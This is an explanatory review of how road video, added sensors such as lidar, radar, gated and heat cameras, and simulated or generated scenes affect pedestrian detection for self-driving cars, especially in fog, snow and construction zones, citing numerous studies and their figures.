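An engineer can search stored images by typing a description such as "person with umbrella, night". A model trained on captioned pictures converts the text and every image into lists of numbers, and the software ranks the images by how closely their lists match the text's. But the engineer has to think of what to search for. VLMine, a system described by Bogdoll and colleagues, avoids this by using a model to write a description of each image and then picking out the images whose descriptions contain unusual words.

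Their own search runs five general-purpose models on each image, prompts each with words such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and keeps a box only if three of the five agree on it. The models are unreliable on their own. On 1,260 hand-labelled people, the candidate with the highest detection rate found 44%, and only 18% of its boxes were correct. The most precise candidate was right 68% of the time but found fewer than 2% of the people.

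Voting removes many wrong boxes, but also real people. Given the detection rates of the five chosen models, a person would get three votes about 19% of the time if the models' misses were independent. They surely aren't, since a half-hidden person in the dark is hard for all of them to detect. The people who remain after the vote will therefore tend to be easy to see. This makes voting fine for finding pedestrians in video of mostly empty road, but much less good for finding the pedestrians a car would miss.

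### Labelling with hindsight

A program that labels recordings can use what happened after each moment as well as before it, while a car has to judge from what it has seen so far. Waymo published a program of this kind for lidar in 2021, according to *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (2024). *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later Waymo study, used one to label most of a collection of over 50 million ten-second clips.

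Suppose a car is driving at 25 mph towards a pedestrian standing 70 metres away. In the first frame she returns four laser reflections, too few for any detector to identify her confidently. Five seconds later she is 15 metres away and returns hundreds. A labelling model detects her there, tracks her back through the recording, and draws a box around the four reflections in the first frame. The car's detector can then train on that frame to recognise distant pedestrians. The labelling model can also be much bigger and slower than any model on the car, because it doesn't have to run in real time.

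With this method, a person the labelling model misses in every frame gets no label, because there is no track to follow back. Li, Huang and colleagues also ignored automatic labels with a confidence below 0.3, which discards uncertain detections of real people along with false alarms. The people left unlabelled are likely to resemble those the car already misses, so automatic labels are probably scarcest where the detector most needs examples.

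Hand labels are therefore still useful. Li, Huang and colleagues trained a mid-sized version of their detector in three ways and scored it on Waymo's public dataset, using a 0 to 100 measure averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It scored 66.8 when trained on the public data alone, 71.5 when trained on the automatic labels first, and 75.7 when it was also trained on 600,000 hand-labelled segments between those two stages. The hand-labelled set added nearly as much to the score as the automatic one, with about one segment for every 80.

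### What labels cost and how often they are wrong

If an annotator takes ten seconds to draw and check a box, the 2.8 million pedestrian boxes in the dataset that Sun and colleagues describe would take about 7,800 hours, or four years of full-time work. Li, Huang and colleagues' collection has 431 billion boxes, which would take more than 600,000 years at the same speed. Software that fills in boxes between frames speeds up annotators, but not enough to matter at that scale.

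Labelling mistakes do harm in both training and testing. If annotators overlook 3 people in every 100, a detector that finds all 100 will have three correct detections counted as false alarms, so its measured precision can't exceed 97%.

Machine-made labels are much worse for some objects than for others. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on ROADWork, their collection of construction-zone images. They gave a general-purpose model hand-drawn boxes and had it trace the outline of the object inside each one. A detector trained on these outlines scored 24.7, against 29.9 for one trained on hand-drawn outlines. Nearly all of the drop came from unusual equipment. The score for arrow boards fell by 26.9 points, while the score for workers fell by only 1.2 and the score for police officers rose by 2.1. The machine's outlines were therefore good enough for people, provided a human had already drawn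 the box.

Automatic labelling worked less well for naming objects. Ghosh and colleagues used a general model to suggest boxes for some of their images, but it misnamed so many objects that they discarded its names and assigned every category by hand.

Correct labels can also be unusable. Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, wanted to use the ROADWork dataset for a test car in Berlin. Most of the dataset's 15 object categories either didn't mark the edge of a construction site or didn't fit German practice, so they relabelled the dataset with four categories and kept about 4,200 of its 7,416 images.

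### ROADWork

ROADWork, a dataset of road work zones, is probably the best-documented attempt to fill one gap in road data. Ghosh and colleagues took 2,338 of the images with an iPhone in a car around Pittsburgh and found the other 5,078 in an open archive of road-inspection video. A general model and a cone detector, both with low confidence cut-offs so that they would miss little, picked out candidate frames, and people chose among them. The images cover 18 US cities. The dataset also includes video, and *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,375 clips of cars driving through the zones.

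Ghosh and colleagues first tested whether the new labels were needed. Large general models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and some can look for any object a user names. The researchers tested two of these models on the 15 kinds of construction object, and the better one had an average precision (AP) of 4.2 out of 100. Mask R-CNN, a detector design from 2017, reached 30.4 after training on ROADWork. About half a point of that 26.2-point gain came from pasting cut-out objects into other training images, and the rest came from the labels.

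A score of 30.4 is still poor, although it averages over strict overlap thresholds, and the score at 50% overlap is 48.2. The average also gives road workers no more weight than cones or message boards. The result is good evidence that general models had barely learned to recognise the objects in a construction zone, but weaker evidence of how many more workers the trained detector would find.

Ghosh and colleagues then used the detectors to search for construction zones in two existing driving datasets. They counted an image as a zone if it contained at least three construction objects of at least two kinds, covering at least a tenth of the picture. In BDD100K, the general model found 32 images, about half of them real zones, while the ROADWork detector found 411, with 85% correct. In Mapillary, a worldwide collection, the count rose from 125 to 558, including zones in Europe and Asia. This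 helps the data loop, because a detector trained on one batch of rare scenes finds the next batch faster. However, the rule excludes zones that are small in the picture, and the counts do not measure how many zones the searches missed.

When Ghosh and colleagues added labelled images one city at a time and tested on all the cities, the score rose by 7.4 points in total. They then trained on one city's labels plus unlabelled images from the rest, using recent methods designed for this, but the unlabelled images barely helped. Compared with a detector trained on labels from every city, AP50 was 5.4 points lower for cones, 13.8 for barricades and 20.7 for vertical panels, which differ in appearance from city to city. So local labels improve detection, but a company seems to need them in each new city, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that the world has more than 500 cities of over a million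 people.

Results from Berlin were more encouraging. Wullrich and colleagues trained a detector first on their relabelled US images and then on 2,000 images from Berlin. The Berlin set had only 89 traffic cones, but the detector still recognised cones well, having already trained on more than 18,500 American ones. They then ran an early version on 20 hours of recorded driving, checked its output by hand in about 100,000 frames, and found errors in about 3,200. After they added those frames and similar ones to the training data as examples of ordinary scenery, false alarms fell by over 80% and misses by 25%. The detector had not trained on the test images, but many of them came from the same drives, so the result shows improvement on familiar kinds of mistakes. The study also tested detection of barriers, cones and panels, not pedestrians.

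### What more hours buy

The evidence above concerns well-chosen examples, but several groups have also measured the effect of simply adding more hours of video. Most of them score a model's planned path by its average distance from the path a human driver took, which measures driving and reflects detection only indirectly.

Zheng and colleagues trained on sets of 10,000 to 4 million clips, the largest totalling about 30,000 hours. The error was proportional to the number of clips raised to the power −0.188, so each doubling of the data cut it by about 12%. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a much smaller gain at the top of their range. Their NVIDIA model predicted the car's position three seconds ahead, and doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or 2.6%.

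They fitted a curve of the form error = floor + *b* × hours^(−0.396) and extended it. By that curve, a further 1% improvement needs about 4,000 more hours of video, 3% needs 29,000, and 5% needs 273,000. The requirement grows this quickly because the floor, which this model could not pass with any amount of extra video, is only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours. But the floor depends partly on the model, since a larger one matched the 8,192-hour error with about 3,000 hours. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a similar flattening on a newer NVIDIA system, where going from 500,000 to 2 million video segments lowered the error only from 0.880 to 0.874 metres.

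Results from simulated driving conflict on whether more data keeps helping. Naumann and colleagues' model drove further before leaving the road as its training data grew to 256 hours, but then stopped improving, at about a kilometre, on two nearly empty motorway scenes. At Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of data, and failures kept falling as they increased the model size, data and computing budget together. A tenfold increase in computing called for a model about four times as large and nearly three times as much data.

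The two studies differ in almost every respect, so they don't refute each other. Baniodeh and colleagues had filtered their recordings to keep them "valid, interesting and diverse", and their simulator included other traffic. Their model also started from a finished list of objects and did no perception itself. Their results are encouraging for planning, but they aren't evidence about missed pedestrians.

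The closest evidence on detection itself comes from Li, Huang and colleagues, who found that more examples reduced training error at every model size they tried, up to 51.2 million examples, though by less each time. On Waymo's public dataset, their best detector reached an AP of 81.4 for pedestrians, only 1.3 points above the previous best, while cyclists, a much rarer class, gained 6.4 points. Some of that improvement came from a bigger model rather than more data. They attribute the shrinking returns partly to the quality of the automatic labels and partly to repetition in the driving data.

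### Common scenes and targeted collection

The main objection to collecting and labelling more road video is that an extra hour of fleet driving mostly repeats what the company has already recorded. In Naumann and colleagues' data, 91.8% of the driving was keeping to a lane, 9% took place at night, and 5% was on snow or ice. Another 8,192 hours of similar driving would add about 7,500 hours of staying in lane and 250 of changing lanes.

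Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, examined how more training data changes driving models internally. Performance in simulation levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. They trained simple classifiers to read a model's predictions of where nearby vehicles would go from its internal activity. With more data, the models got better at disregarding distant cars, but in near-collisions they still detected the dangerous car too late. The study covered only vehicles, but pedestrians are unlikely to be easier.

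Developers don't have to collect video at random. Zheng and colleagues sorted their clips into 23 types of scene and chose two, both involving side roads, on which their model drove badly. They kept the training set at 2 million clips but included more clips of those two types.

| Scene | Clips in training | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes at a side road | 4,972 | 0.79 m |
| | 7,218 | 0.71 m |
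| | 21,836 | 0.53 m |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.79 m |
| | 1,485 | 0.65 m |
| | 2,569 | 0.59 m |

Adding 1,926 clips, a tenth of one percent of the training set, cut the error for joining a main road by about a quarter. By the 12% rule above, getting the same result from unselected driving would have required more than quadrupling the collection. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which tested computer-generated driving video, also concludes that gains depend on both how much data is added and how well it matches the rare case. Zheng and colleagues' comparison covers only two types of scene and does not show whether driving got worse in the scenes that the added clips displaced.

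Zheng and colleagues also removed two other types of scene from training, one of them steering round an obstacle at motorway speed. With 50,000 clips, the model did badly on both. With 2 million, it did about as well as on similar scenes it had trained on, apparently by combining fast driving with what it had learned about obstacles at low speed. If detectors behave the same way, a company might not need video of people with umbrellas on rainy nights if it has plenty of video of umbrellas, night and rain separately. However, two scene types are limited evidence for this.

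Targeted collection seems a good answer to the complaint about common scenes, but it depends on knowing what to target. Zheng and colleagues' types and Xu and colleagues' search for rare cases both relied partly on what software had already detected, so they could overlook a pedestrian the software had missed. Targeted collections are also limited to the conditions in which people filmed. ROADWork addressed a shortage of construction-zone video but has almost none from nighttime. Even Waymo, which has far more road video than any university, has had trouble in construction zones.

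## The case for adding lidar, radar and heat cameras

Extra video can only teach a detector to use what the camera recorded. If fog, glare or ice on the lens has completely hidden a person, labelling more such pictures won't make that person detectable. People who favour adding other kinds of sensor start from this limit, and they can quantify it for fog.

### How fog erases a person

By the formula behind Foggy Cityscapes, fog of thickness *b* (the earlier β) lets through a fraction e^(−*bd*) of the light from a person at distance *d* and fills in the rest with its own glow. The person's contrast with the empty fog behind them shrinks by the same fraction:

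*C* = *C*₀ · e^(−*bd*)

Here *C*₀ is the contrast in clear air. Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is roughly 3/*b* because e^(−3) is about 0.05. With a visibility of 50 metres, *b* is 0.06 per metre, so for a person 40 metres away, e^(−2.4), or 9%, of their contrast remains. At 80 metres, 0.8% remains.

Suppose a camera records brightness in 256 steps, and a dark coat would be 60 steps darker than the fog behind it if there were no fog between the coat and the camera. At 40 metres in the fog, the difference is about five steps, which a detector could learn to use. At 80 metres it is half a step, so the coat and the fog are often recorded as the same value. Finer steps help only until sensor noise hides the difference.

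Fog can hurt a detector by erasing contrast or because the detector was poorly trained for it. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) separated these effects in *FogDrive* by simulating the same scenes in clear air and in three thicknesses of fog. A camera detector trained on clear scenes had an AP50 of 0.69 in clear air and 0.27 in fog with 50-metre visibility. When trained on that fog instead, it scored 0.65, so about 90% of the loss was a training problem that more data fixed. They attribute the rest to vehicles more than 50 metres away, where fog "destroys information". Using software to remove the fog from the images before detection recovered at most about half of the loss.

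The study covered only vehicles, which are bigger than people, and its computer-made images may preserve faint contrasts that a real camera would lose. Still, it suggests that the argument from physics applies mainly to people beyond the visibility distance. By the earlier calculation, a car travelling at about 38 mph on a wet road needs 50 metres to stop. Training on fog might be enough below that speed, but at higher speeds the camera detector would have to find people the camera barely recorded.

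Glare and dirt remove information more abruptly. Low sun can push pixels to their maximum value, so that a person and the sky behind them look identical in the image. Snow, rain or ice can cover the lens. In *DinoRADE*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) went through the 35,000 frames of K-Radar, a set of recordings in seven kinds of weather, and estimated that the weather had completely blocked the camera in 4,900 and heavily blocked it in another 4,800.

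### Lidar, radar and two other cameras

Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, and it works well in low sun because it detects only a narrow band of wavelengths. In fog it does worse than a camera, because its light has to cross the fog twice. Fog reduces the echo to e^(−2*bd*) of its clear-air strength, where *b* is the fog's extinction coefficient and *d* is the distance. At 40 metres in 50-metre visibility, this leaves 0.8%, compared with 9% for the camera's one-way path. Droplets near the car also reflect the pulse. If their reflection is stronger than the person's echo, the sensor records a point in mid-air a few metres away and nothing where the person is. Snowflakes produce similar false points.

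*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) measured lidar's range in a chamber filled with artificial fog. When visibility was below 50 metres, lidar reached only 25 metres, barely enough to stop from 25 mph on a wet road. In Panwar and colleagues' simulation, lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres in the densest fog. A lidar detector scored between 0.76 and 0.78 in that fog, whatever mixture of fog it had trained on, compared with 0.90 or more in light fog. Panwar and colleagues call this a physical limit that more training data cannot overcome.

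Better lidar hardware might improve detection in fog a little. A "full-waveform" lidar records the whole returning signal rather than just its peaks, so software can search for an object's faint echo behind the reflections from the droplets. *Fog-FWL* (2026) is a dataset for training such software, but so far it covers only artificial fog and nearby vehicles.

Fog barely weakens car radar, because the radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long and fog droplets are at most about 0.04 millimetres across. Fog affects lidar more because lidar's waves are only about a thousandth of a millimetre long, smaller than most droplets. Raindrops are larger than fog droplets and weaken radar somewhat, though not by much over the distances a car needs. Leitgeb and colleagues compare detectors of ordinary cars on the K-Radar dataset. The best lidar-only score falls from 82 in normal weather to 37 in heavy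 snow, while a radar-only detector's score goes from 66 to 69.

Pedestrians are much harder than cars for radar to detect. The radar on Bijelic and colleagues' test car could separate directions one degree apart. At 40 metres, that is a gap of 0.7 metres, which is wider than a person, so someone standing beside a parked car can merge with it. Radar does measure speed towards or away from the car, and a walker's swinging arms and legs leave a recognisable pattern in that measurement. But many systems reduce the raw signal to a few points per object, which discards most of the pattern. On K-Radar, a radar-only detector that kept much of the raw signal scored 57 on cars and 5 on pedestrians.

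Radar's long range doesn't always help either. In the widely used nuScenes dataset, the lidar is rated to 70 metres and each radar to 250, but *CLOCs-R* (2026) describes a test on another dataset in which radar added little between 70 and 100 metres.

Two less common cameras help in darkness, and one of them, the gated camera, also helps in fog. It fires a flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when the reflection from a chosen distance is due. Light takes 267 billionths of a second to reach a person 40 metres away and return. The glow from fog droplets in the first ten metres returns within 67 billionths of a second, while the shutter is still closed. Fog still weakens the light on its way to the person and back, but the glow from those nearby droplets is kept out of the image.

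A heat camera, or thermal camera, records the infrared radiation that people and objects give off, so it needs no lighting. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) explains that people stand out because of their body temperature. They should stand out less on a hot road in summer, or in a thick coat whose surface has cooled. Dense fog also dims heat radiation, because the radiation's wavelength is close to the size of the droplets. Heat cameras also tend to have few pixels. The one on Bijelic and colleagues' car had about a sixth as many as the ordinary camera beside it.

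### Combining the readings

A second sensor helps most when it fails in different conditions from the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of people in clear weather, independently of each other. Both then miss the same person 1% of the time. If 2% of people are in thick fog, where each sensor independently misses 80%, both sensors miss 64% of the people in fog. The overall share missed by both rises to 2.3%, and more than half of those missed are in the fog.

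The software also has to handle cases where one sensor is working and the other isn't, and how it does so depends largely on the stage at which it combines their data.

Early fusion combines the raw readings, for example by adding the lidar distance to each pixel of the image, and feeds the result to one network. This lets the network use evidence that is faint in both sensors' readings. But a network trained in clear weather may learn that a real object always has lidar points on it. When fog removes the points, the fault affects every later calculation.

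In middle fusion, the network first processes each sensor's data separately, then combines the intermediate results, often on a map of the ground seen from above. This design does well on clear-weather benchmarks. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* that it is still brittle, because one corrupted sensor spoils the shared map, and engineers often have to retrain the whole network on recordings of that corruption.

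Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and merges the resulting lists of boxes. If the lidar fails, the system still has the camera's list. Engineers can also replace one detector without changing the other. However, each detector discards its weakest evidence before the merge, so a person who is faint in both sensors' data may be on neither list.

Venkatachalam and colleagues merge the lists with Bayes' rule. For each sensor, they calculate how much more often a given confidence score occurs on real people than on empty background, then multiply these ratios. If a camera score occurs six times as often on people as on background, and a low lidar score occurs a fifth as often, the product is 1.2. If one real person was expected for every 24 false candidates, this candidate has about a 5% chance of being a person, and a car that keeps only boxes above 10% would ignore it.

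But in fog, real people get low lidar scores too, so a low score is little evidence against a person and its ratio should be close to 1. The product is then 6, the chance of a person is 20%, and the car keeps the box. Venkatachalam and colleagues train a small network to estimate this correction from the camera image around each candidate.

### Seeing Through Fog

An experiment by Bijelic and colleagues made this problem well known. They drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019 with ordinary, gated and heat cameras, lidar and radar. They trained their detectors only on data from clear weather and tested them on data from all other weather. The table shows average precision (out of 100) for cars that are moderately difficult to detect.

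| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 76 | 79 | 78 | 74 |
| Lidar only | 57 | 55 | 25 | 52 |
| Radar only | 9 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Four sensors, joined at the start | 77 | 78 | 69 | 74 |
| Four sensors, joined just before the boxes | 78 | 79 | 68 | 75 |
| Four sensors, weighted by information | 86 | 88 | 81 | 84 |

Both simple ways of combining the four sensors (ordinary camera, gated camera, lidar and radar) did worse in dense fog than the ordinary camera alone. The version in the last row divides each sensor's picture into small patches and measures how much the values in each patch vary. A patch of blank fog varies little, so the network gives it less weight. During training, the researchers also blanked out sensors at random so that the network would not depend on any one of them.

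The camera's steady score slightly overstates how well it copes with bad weather. Bijelic and colleagues note that roads are emptier in such weather and fewer cars hide one another, which makes the scenes easier. Their "dense" fog also included any fog with visibility under 100 metres, in which a car 30 metres away can keep up to 41% of its contrast. The detectors are now old, and none of these scores are for detecting people. But the lidar result is still a warning against adding only lidar to protect pedestrians in fog, because fog degrades lidar more than the other sensors.

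### People in fog, snow and rain

Venkatachalam and colleagues tested their method on pedestrians, using ready-made detectors on German street recordings. They added simulated fog to both the images and the lidar points. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Visibility | Camera only | Lidar only | Late fusion | Late fusion with fog correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
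| 75 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 50 m | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Here even plain late fusion scored higher than the camera alone at every thickness of fog, although lidar's score fell by more than half. The correction raised the fusion score by up to 0.07. It probably benefited from being trained on the same three thicknesses of simulated fog used in the test. Because it estimates the conditions from the camera image, a blocked lens could make it less accurate.

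*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) tests pedestrian detection in real fog and snow, using the recordings from Bijelic and colleagues' drives. Its network combines an ordinary camera, a gated camera, lidar and radar, and gives radar more weight relative to lidar as distance grows. The table compares it with the best of four camera-and-lidar systems at each distance, with scores again out of 100.

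| Condition | 0–30 m | 30–50 m | 50–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 78 → 80 | 67 → 71 | 30 → 40 |
| Night | 74 → 75 | 61 → 68 | 23 → 27 |
| Fog | 79 → 83 | 58 → 67 | 17 → 34 |
| Snow | 76 → 87 | 67 → 81 | 26 → 41 |

The extra sensors helped most in detecting distant people in fog, where the score doubled but was still poor. Within 30 metres in fog, the camera-and-lidar systems did nearly as well without them. The scoring is also lenient, since a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by as little as 10% in three dimensions.

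These comparisons mix the effect of better sensors with that of a better network. Palladin and colleagues partly separated the two by adding sensors to one network and scoring how well it detected people 50 to 80 metres away. By day, adding radar to the camera and lidar raised the score from 29 to 35. At night, radar alone added almost nothing, but radar and the gated camera together raised the score from 21 to 27. They didn't repeat this test in fog, so it is unclear how much each sensor contributes there.

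Radar and an ordinary camera make a cheaper pair. Leitgeb and colleagues combined them on K-Radar, using a large general-purpose vision model to process the images, and raised the pedestrian score from 5 with radar alone to 33. The pair scored 51 in fog, 30 in sleet, 1 in normal weather and 0 in rain. The rain recordings used for training contained no pedestrians, and pedestrians made up only 1.6% of labelled objects in normal weather, against 24% in fog. The fog scenes were also simpler, so these scores are not evidence that rain hides people more than fog does.

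### How Waymo prepares for snow

Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar together, and much of its winter programme aims to keep them clear. An automatic cleaning system with heating elements removes snow and dirt so that the car doesn't have to pull over. The company regularly drives in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada to collect recordings. Its models classify the road surface as snow, slush, ice or normal, and the car adjusts its speed and braking to match. Cars also share their weather measurements with the rest of the fleet in that city.

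Waymo then tests on closed courses, where engineers make the car lose grip on ice, and in simulation, where they can recreate events such as the rare snowfall in New Orleans. These measures are sensible, and slower driving helps protect pedestrians because the car doesn't have to detect them from as far away. But Waymo gives no figures for how many pedestrians its system detects in snow.

Waymo's public record in such weather is also short. It opened its service to the public in Denver in September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and began driverless testing in downtown Detroit a month later (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026). That November, it still paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area ahead of forecast storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

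### Cost, disagreement and data

One objection to adding sensors is their price. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes Tesla's bet that a camera-only system will make large fleets affordable, while Waymo pays for three kinds of sensor. Cheaper cars could also be used on more streets, so they might save more people overall even if each one detects pedestrians less well. Processing data from another sensor can also slow detection. When Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two lidar-and-radar detectors, the faster one dropped from 9.8 to 7.0 frames a second and the slower one from 5.4 to 4.2. At 4.2 frames a second, a car doing 25 mph travels 2.7 metres between frames.

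The sensors also have to be aligned with one another. If a camera's mounting is half a degree out, a person 50 metres away appears 44 centimetres from their true position, about the width of their body, and the software may match their lidar points to the background beside them. Park and colleagues handle small alignment errors by having the software search neighbouring pixels for the best match during training.

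Disagreement between sensors about whether anyone is there is harder to settle. A car that brakes when any sensor reports a person misses fewer people, but it also brakes for every sensor's false alarms, and Uber built in its one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. Adding a bad sensor can also make detection worse than using the good ones alone. When weather fully blocked the camera, adding it lowered the score of Park and colleagues' better lidar-and-radar detector from 59 to 56, and that of the other from 39 to between 25 and 31, depending on how they trained it.

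To fix this, they had people sort the images into clean, partly blocked and fully blocked, and trained the network to estimate how far to trust each part of the picture. With a blocked camera, the two detectors then scored 59 and 38, about the same as with no camera. With a partly blocked camera, they did slightly better than before. These tests covered only cars.

Adding sensors still requires labelled bad-weather data, and may require more of it. A detector that uses radar can't learn from existing camera video, so people have to label radar recordings too, usually with help from the lidar or camera that the weather has degraded. Dense fog is also rare. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that it occurs in 0.01% of typical North American driving, and their own 10,000 kilometres of winter driving in northern Europe yielded about 1,000 labelled frames of it.

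Randomly blanking out sensors during training avoids part of this problem, because it imitates a dead sensor using clear-weather recordings that already have labels. It doesn't imitate a sensor that returns plausible but wrong readings, such as lidar points on snowflakes, and it doesn't add the pedestrians missing from Leitgeb and colleagues' rain recordings.

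## The case for needing fewer labels: simulated scenes and pretrained models

More video and more sensors both require recordings of people in bad conditions, and those recordings are scarce. The most dangerous scenes, such as a child running in front of a car, are even harder to get because they can't be staged with real children.

Some engineers argue that pedestrian detectors can be trained with fewer hand-labelled road scenes. Software that puts a person into a simulated scene can label that person automatically, because it set the person's position. It can also rerun the same crossing in fog, at dusk or with a faster walker while everything else stays the same. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles and calls it "impossible to find every edge case on the road". The other part of the argument is that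 a model that has already learned what people look like from a huge collection of ordinary pictures and video should need far fewer labelled road scenes to become a good detector.

### Painting fog onto clear pictures

The cheapest method adds simulated weather to a clear image and reuses its existing labels. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) describes a version that adds fog to camera and lidar data together. Software first estimates the distance to every pixel. The engineer chooses a visibility, say 150 metres, which sets the thickness of the fog. The software then takes the fog's brightness from pixels more than a kilometre away, usually sky, and makes it grey, because blue sky would otherwise produce blue fog. It blends each pixel with that grey, using the formula used to make the Foggy Cityscapes dataset, so that distant things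 fade most. For each lidar pulse, it calculates the strength of the object's weakened echo and of the fog's own reflection, and keeps the stronger one.

Mohamed and Huang showed 22 volunteers pairs of pictures, and 93% of the time the volunteers judged the newer simulated fog more realistic than fog from an older method. The extra realism did not improve detection. After further training on real fog, a detector first trained on the newer fog had a mean AP of 0.272, against 0.279 for one first trained on the older kind, a difference within the variation between training runs.

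The more important test used 270,000 clear images from Waymo's public dataset. Mohamed and Huang trained one detector on the clear images and two on copies with simulated fog, then tested all three on 1,140 real foggy images from Bijelic and colleagues' drives. The simulated fog didn't help: the clear-weather detector scored 0.065, and the other two scored 0.063 and 0.059. All three scored poorly, partly because the streets and cameras had changed along with the weather. This weakens the encouraging result from Panwar and colleagues, who trained and tested their detector on the same simulated fog.

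Painted fog might still be a useful start. A detector trained only on roughly 800 real foggy pictures scored 0.255. Training first on painted fog and then on the same real pictures gave a lower score at the usual settings, but up to 0.267 when Mohamed and Huang made the second stage adjust the model ten times faster. That best score came from the less realistic fog. They chose the faster setting by trying several on the test pictures, and the detector trained only on real pictures apparently stayed at the usual one, so even this small gain may be overstated.

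Rain is harder to paint, because it also wets the road, mirrors the headlights and leaves drops on the lens.

### Building a construction zone in a simulator

A driving simulator is like a video game that outputs sensor readings. CARLA, an open simulator that many researchers use, comes with invented towns. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make construction zones. An operator places cones, barrels and barriers on a simulated road, following layouts from transport authorities, marks the lane edges, and drives through once. Software then replays the drive in nine combinations of light and rain, saves the camera and lidar readings, and calculates labels from the positions the operator chose, leaving out anything hidden from the camera.

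This produced 149,478 simulated samples, 137,749 from two towns used for training and the rest from four towns held back for testing. Sahu and colleagues added 5,178 real samples from an existing dataset. The model learns to draw lane edges, the edges of the construction zone, and possible paths through it.

In simulated test drives, the best version scored 64.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines the distance completed with penalties for errors. SimLingo, a general driving model about 40 times its size, scored 59.3. Over 211 routes, the smaller model had 47 collisions and SimLingo had 71, though SimLingo successfully completed slightly more routes. About a third of the 211 routes were in the two training towns.

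The model's drawings were much less accurate in new places. Sahu and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines precision and detection rate into a number between 0 and 1. The score fell from 0.93 in the training towns to about 0.44 in the four unseen ones, and from 0.72 to 0.17 for the edges of the construction zone. The unseen towns came from the same simulator, so this drop doesn't include the effect of moving to real roads. For real roads, they trained the model further on three sites and tested it on a fourth, where it scored 0.84 overall and a little over 0.5 on construction-zone edges. They didn't compare it with a model trained on the real samples alone, so the contribution of the simulated ones is unclear.

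WZPlanner also provides little evidence about pedestrian detection, because its model's output doesn't include people. In the test drives, a separate lidar and a hand-written rule slowed the car for anything in its path.

### Rebuilding a street from a dashcam

A simulated town built by hand contains only what its designers put in it. Dashcams have filmed far more real streets than any test fleet, and in *Dash2Sim* Ghosh and colleagues turned ROADWork's construction-zone clips into simulated scenes that driving software can drive through.

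A single camera moving straight ahead sees everything from nearly the same direction. Software can recover the rough shape of the street but not its size. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fetch street-level photographs of the same place, match points in them to points in the video, and take the true scale from the photographs' known positions. On recordings from nuScenes, this reconstructed every daytime scene, with a typical scale error of 0.2%. Without the photographs, the software failed on more than half the scenes and had a typical scale error of 57% on the others. The method then estimates the distance to each pixel, tracks road users and cones through the images, converts the tracks into three-dimensional boxes, and places everything on an independent street map.

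Ghosh and colleagues check each reconstructed scene by replaying the human driver's path in it. All the original drives ended without incident, so a faithful scene should give that path a high score. Of 4,244 reconstructed scenes from 17 US cities, 2,201 passed and were used in the test in which planning software drives the car.

Planners did badly there. One that combines a learned model with safety rules scored 57.5 out of 100, a purely rule-based one scored 53, and three purely learned ones scored between 18 and 33. Removing the other road users hardly changed the scores, so the altered road layout was the main problem.

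The rebuilt scenes were more useful for training. Ghosh and colleagues took a pretrained model that plans directly from camera images and trained it further on 3,732 of them. Its average path error over four seconds fell from 1.39 to 0.81 metres, and its sideways error fell from 0.31 to 0.11 metres. Training on scenes from Los Angeles alone reduced the path error to 0.94 metres and helped in 15 of the other 16 cities. ROADWork's detectors transferred less well between cities, possibly because barricades and panels differ more from place to place than lane shifts do.

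Neither test involves detecting pedestrians. The planners in the driving test receive the position of every object directly, and the test on camera images scores only the path.

### Generating video

A reconstruction contains only what the camera saw, so its images degrade if the simulated car strays far from the original route. A video model can invent the missing parts. Ghosh and colleagues also tried this, using a video model to draw their rebuilt streets as seen from another vehicle.

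The best-known system of this kind is the Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model (since succeeded by Genie 4) trained on a very large and varied collection of video. Waymo trained it further on driving so that it outputs lidar readings as well as camera images. An engineer sets the car's path, arranges the road and the other road users, and types a description of the weather or time of day. The model then generates what the car's sensors would record. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam clip into a simulation of how a Waymo car would have sensed the same scene.

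Waymo's examples of scenes simulated with Genie 3 include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Waymo's announcement gave no benchmark results or independent evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, so how much the simulated scenes help its detectors is not public.

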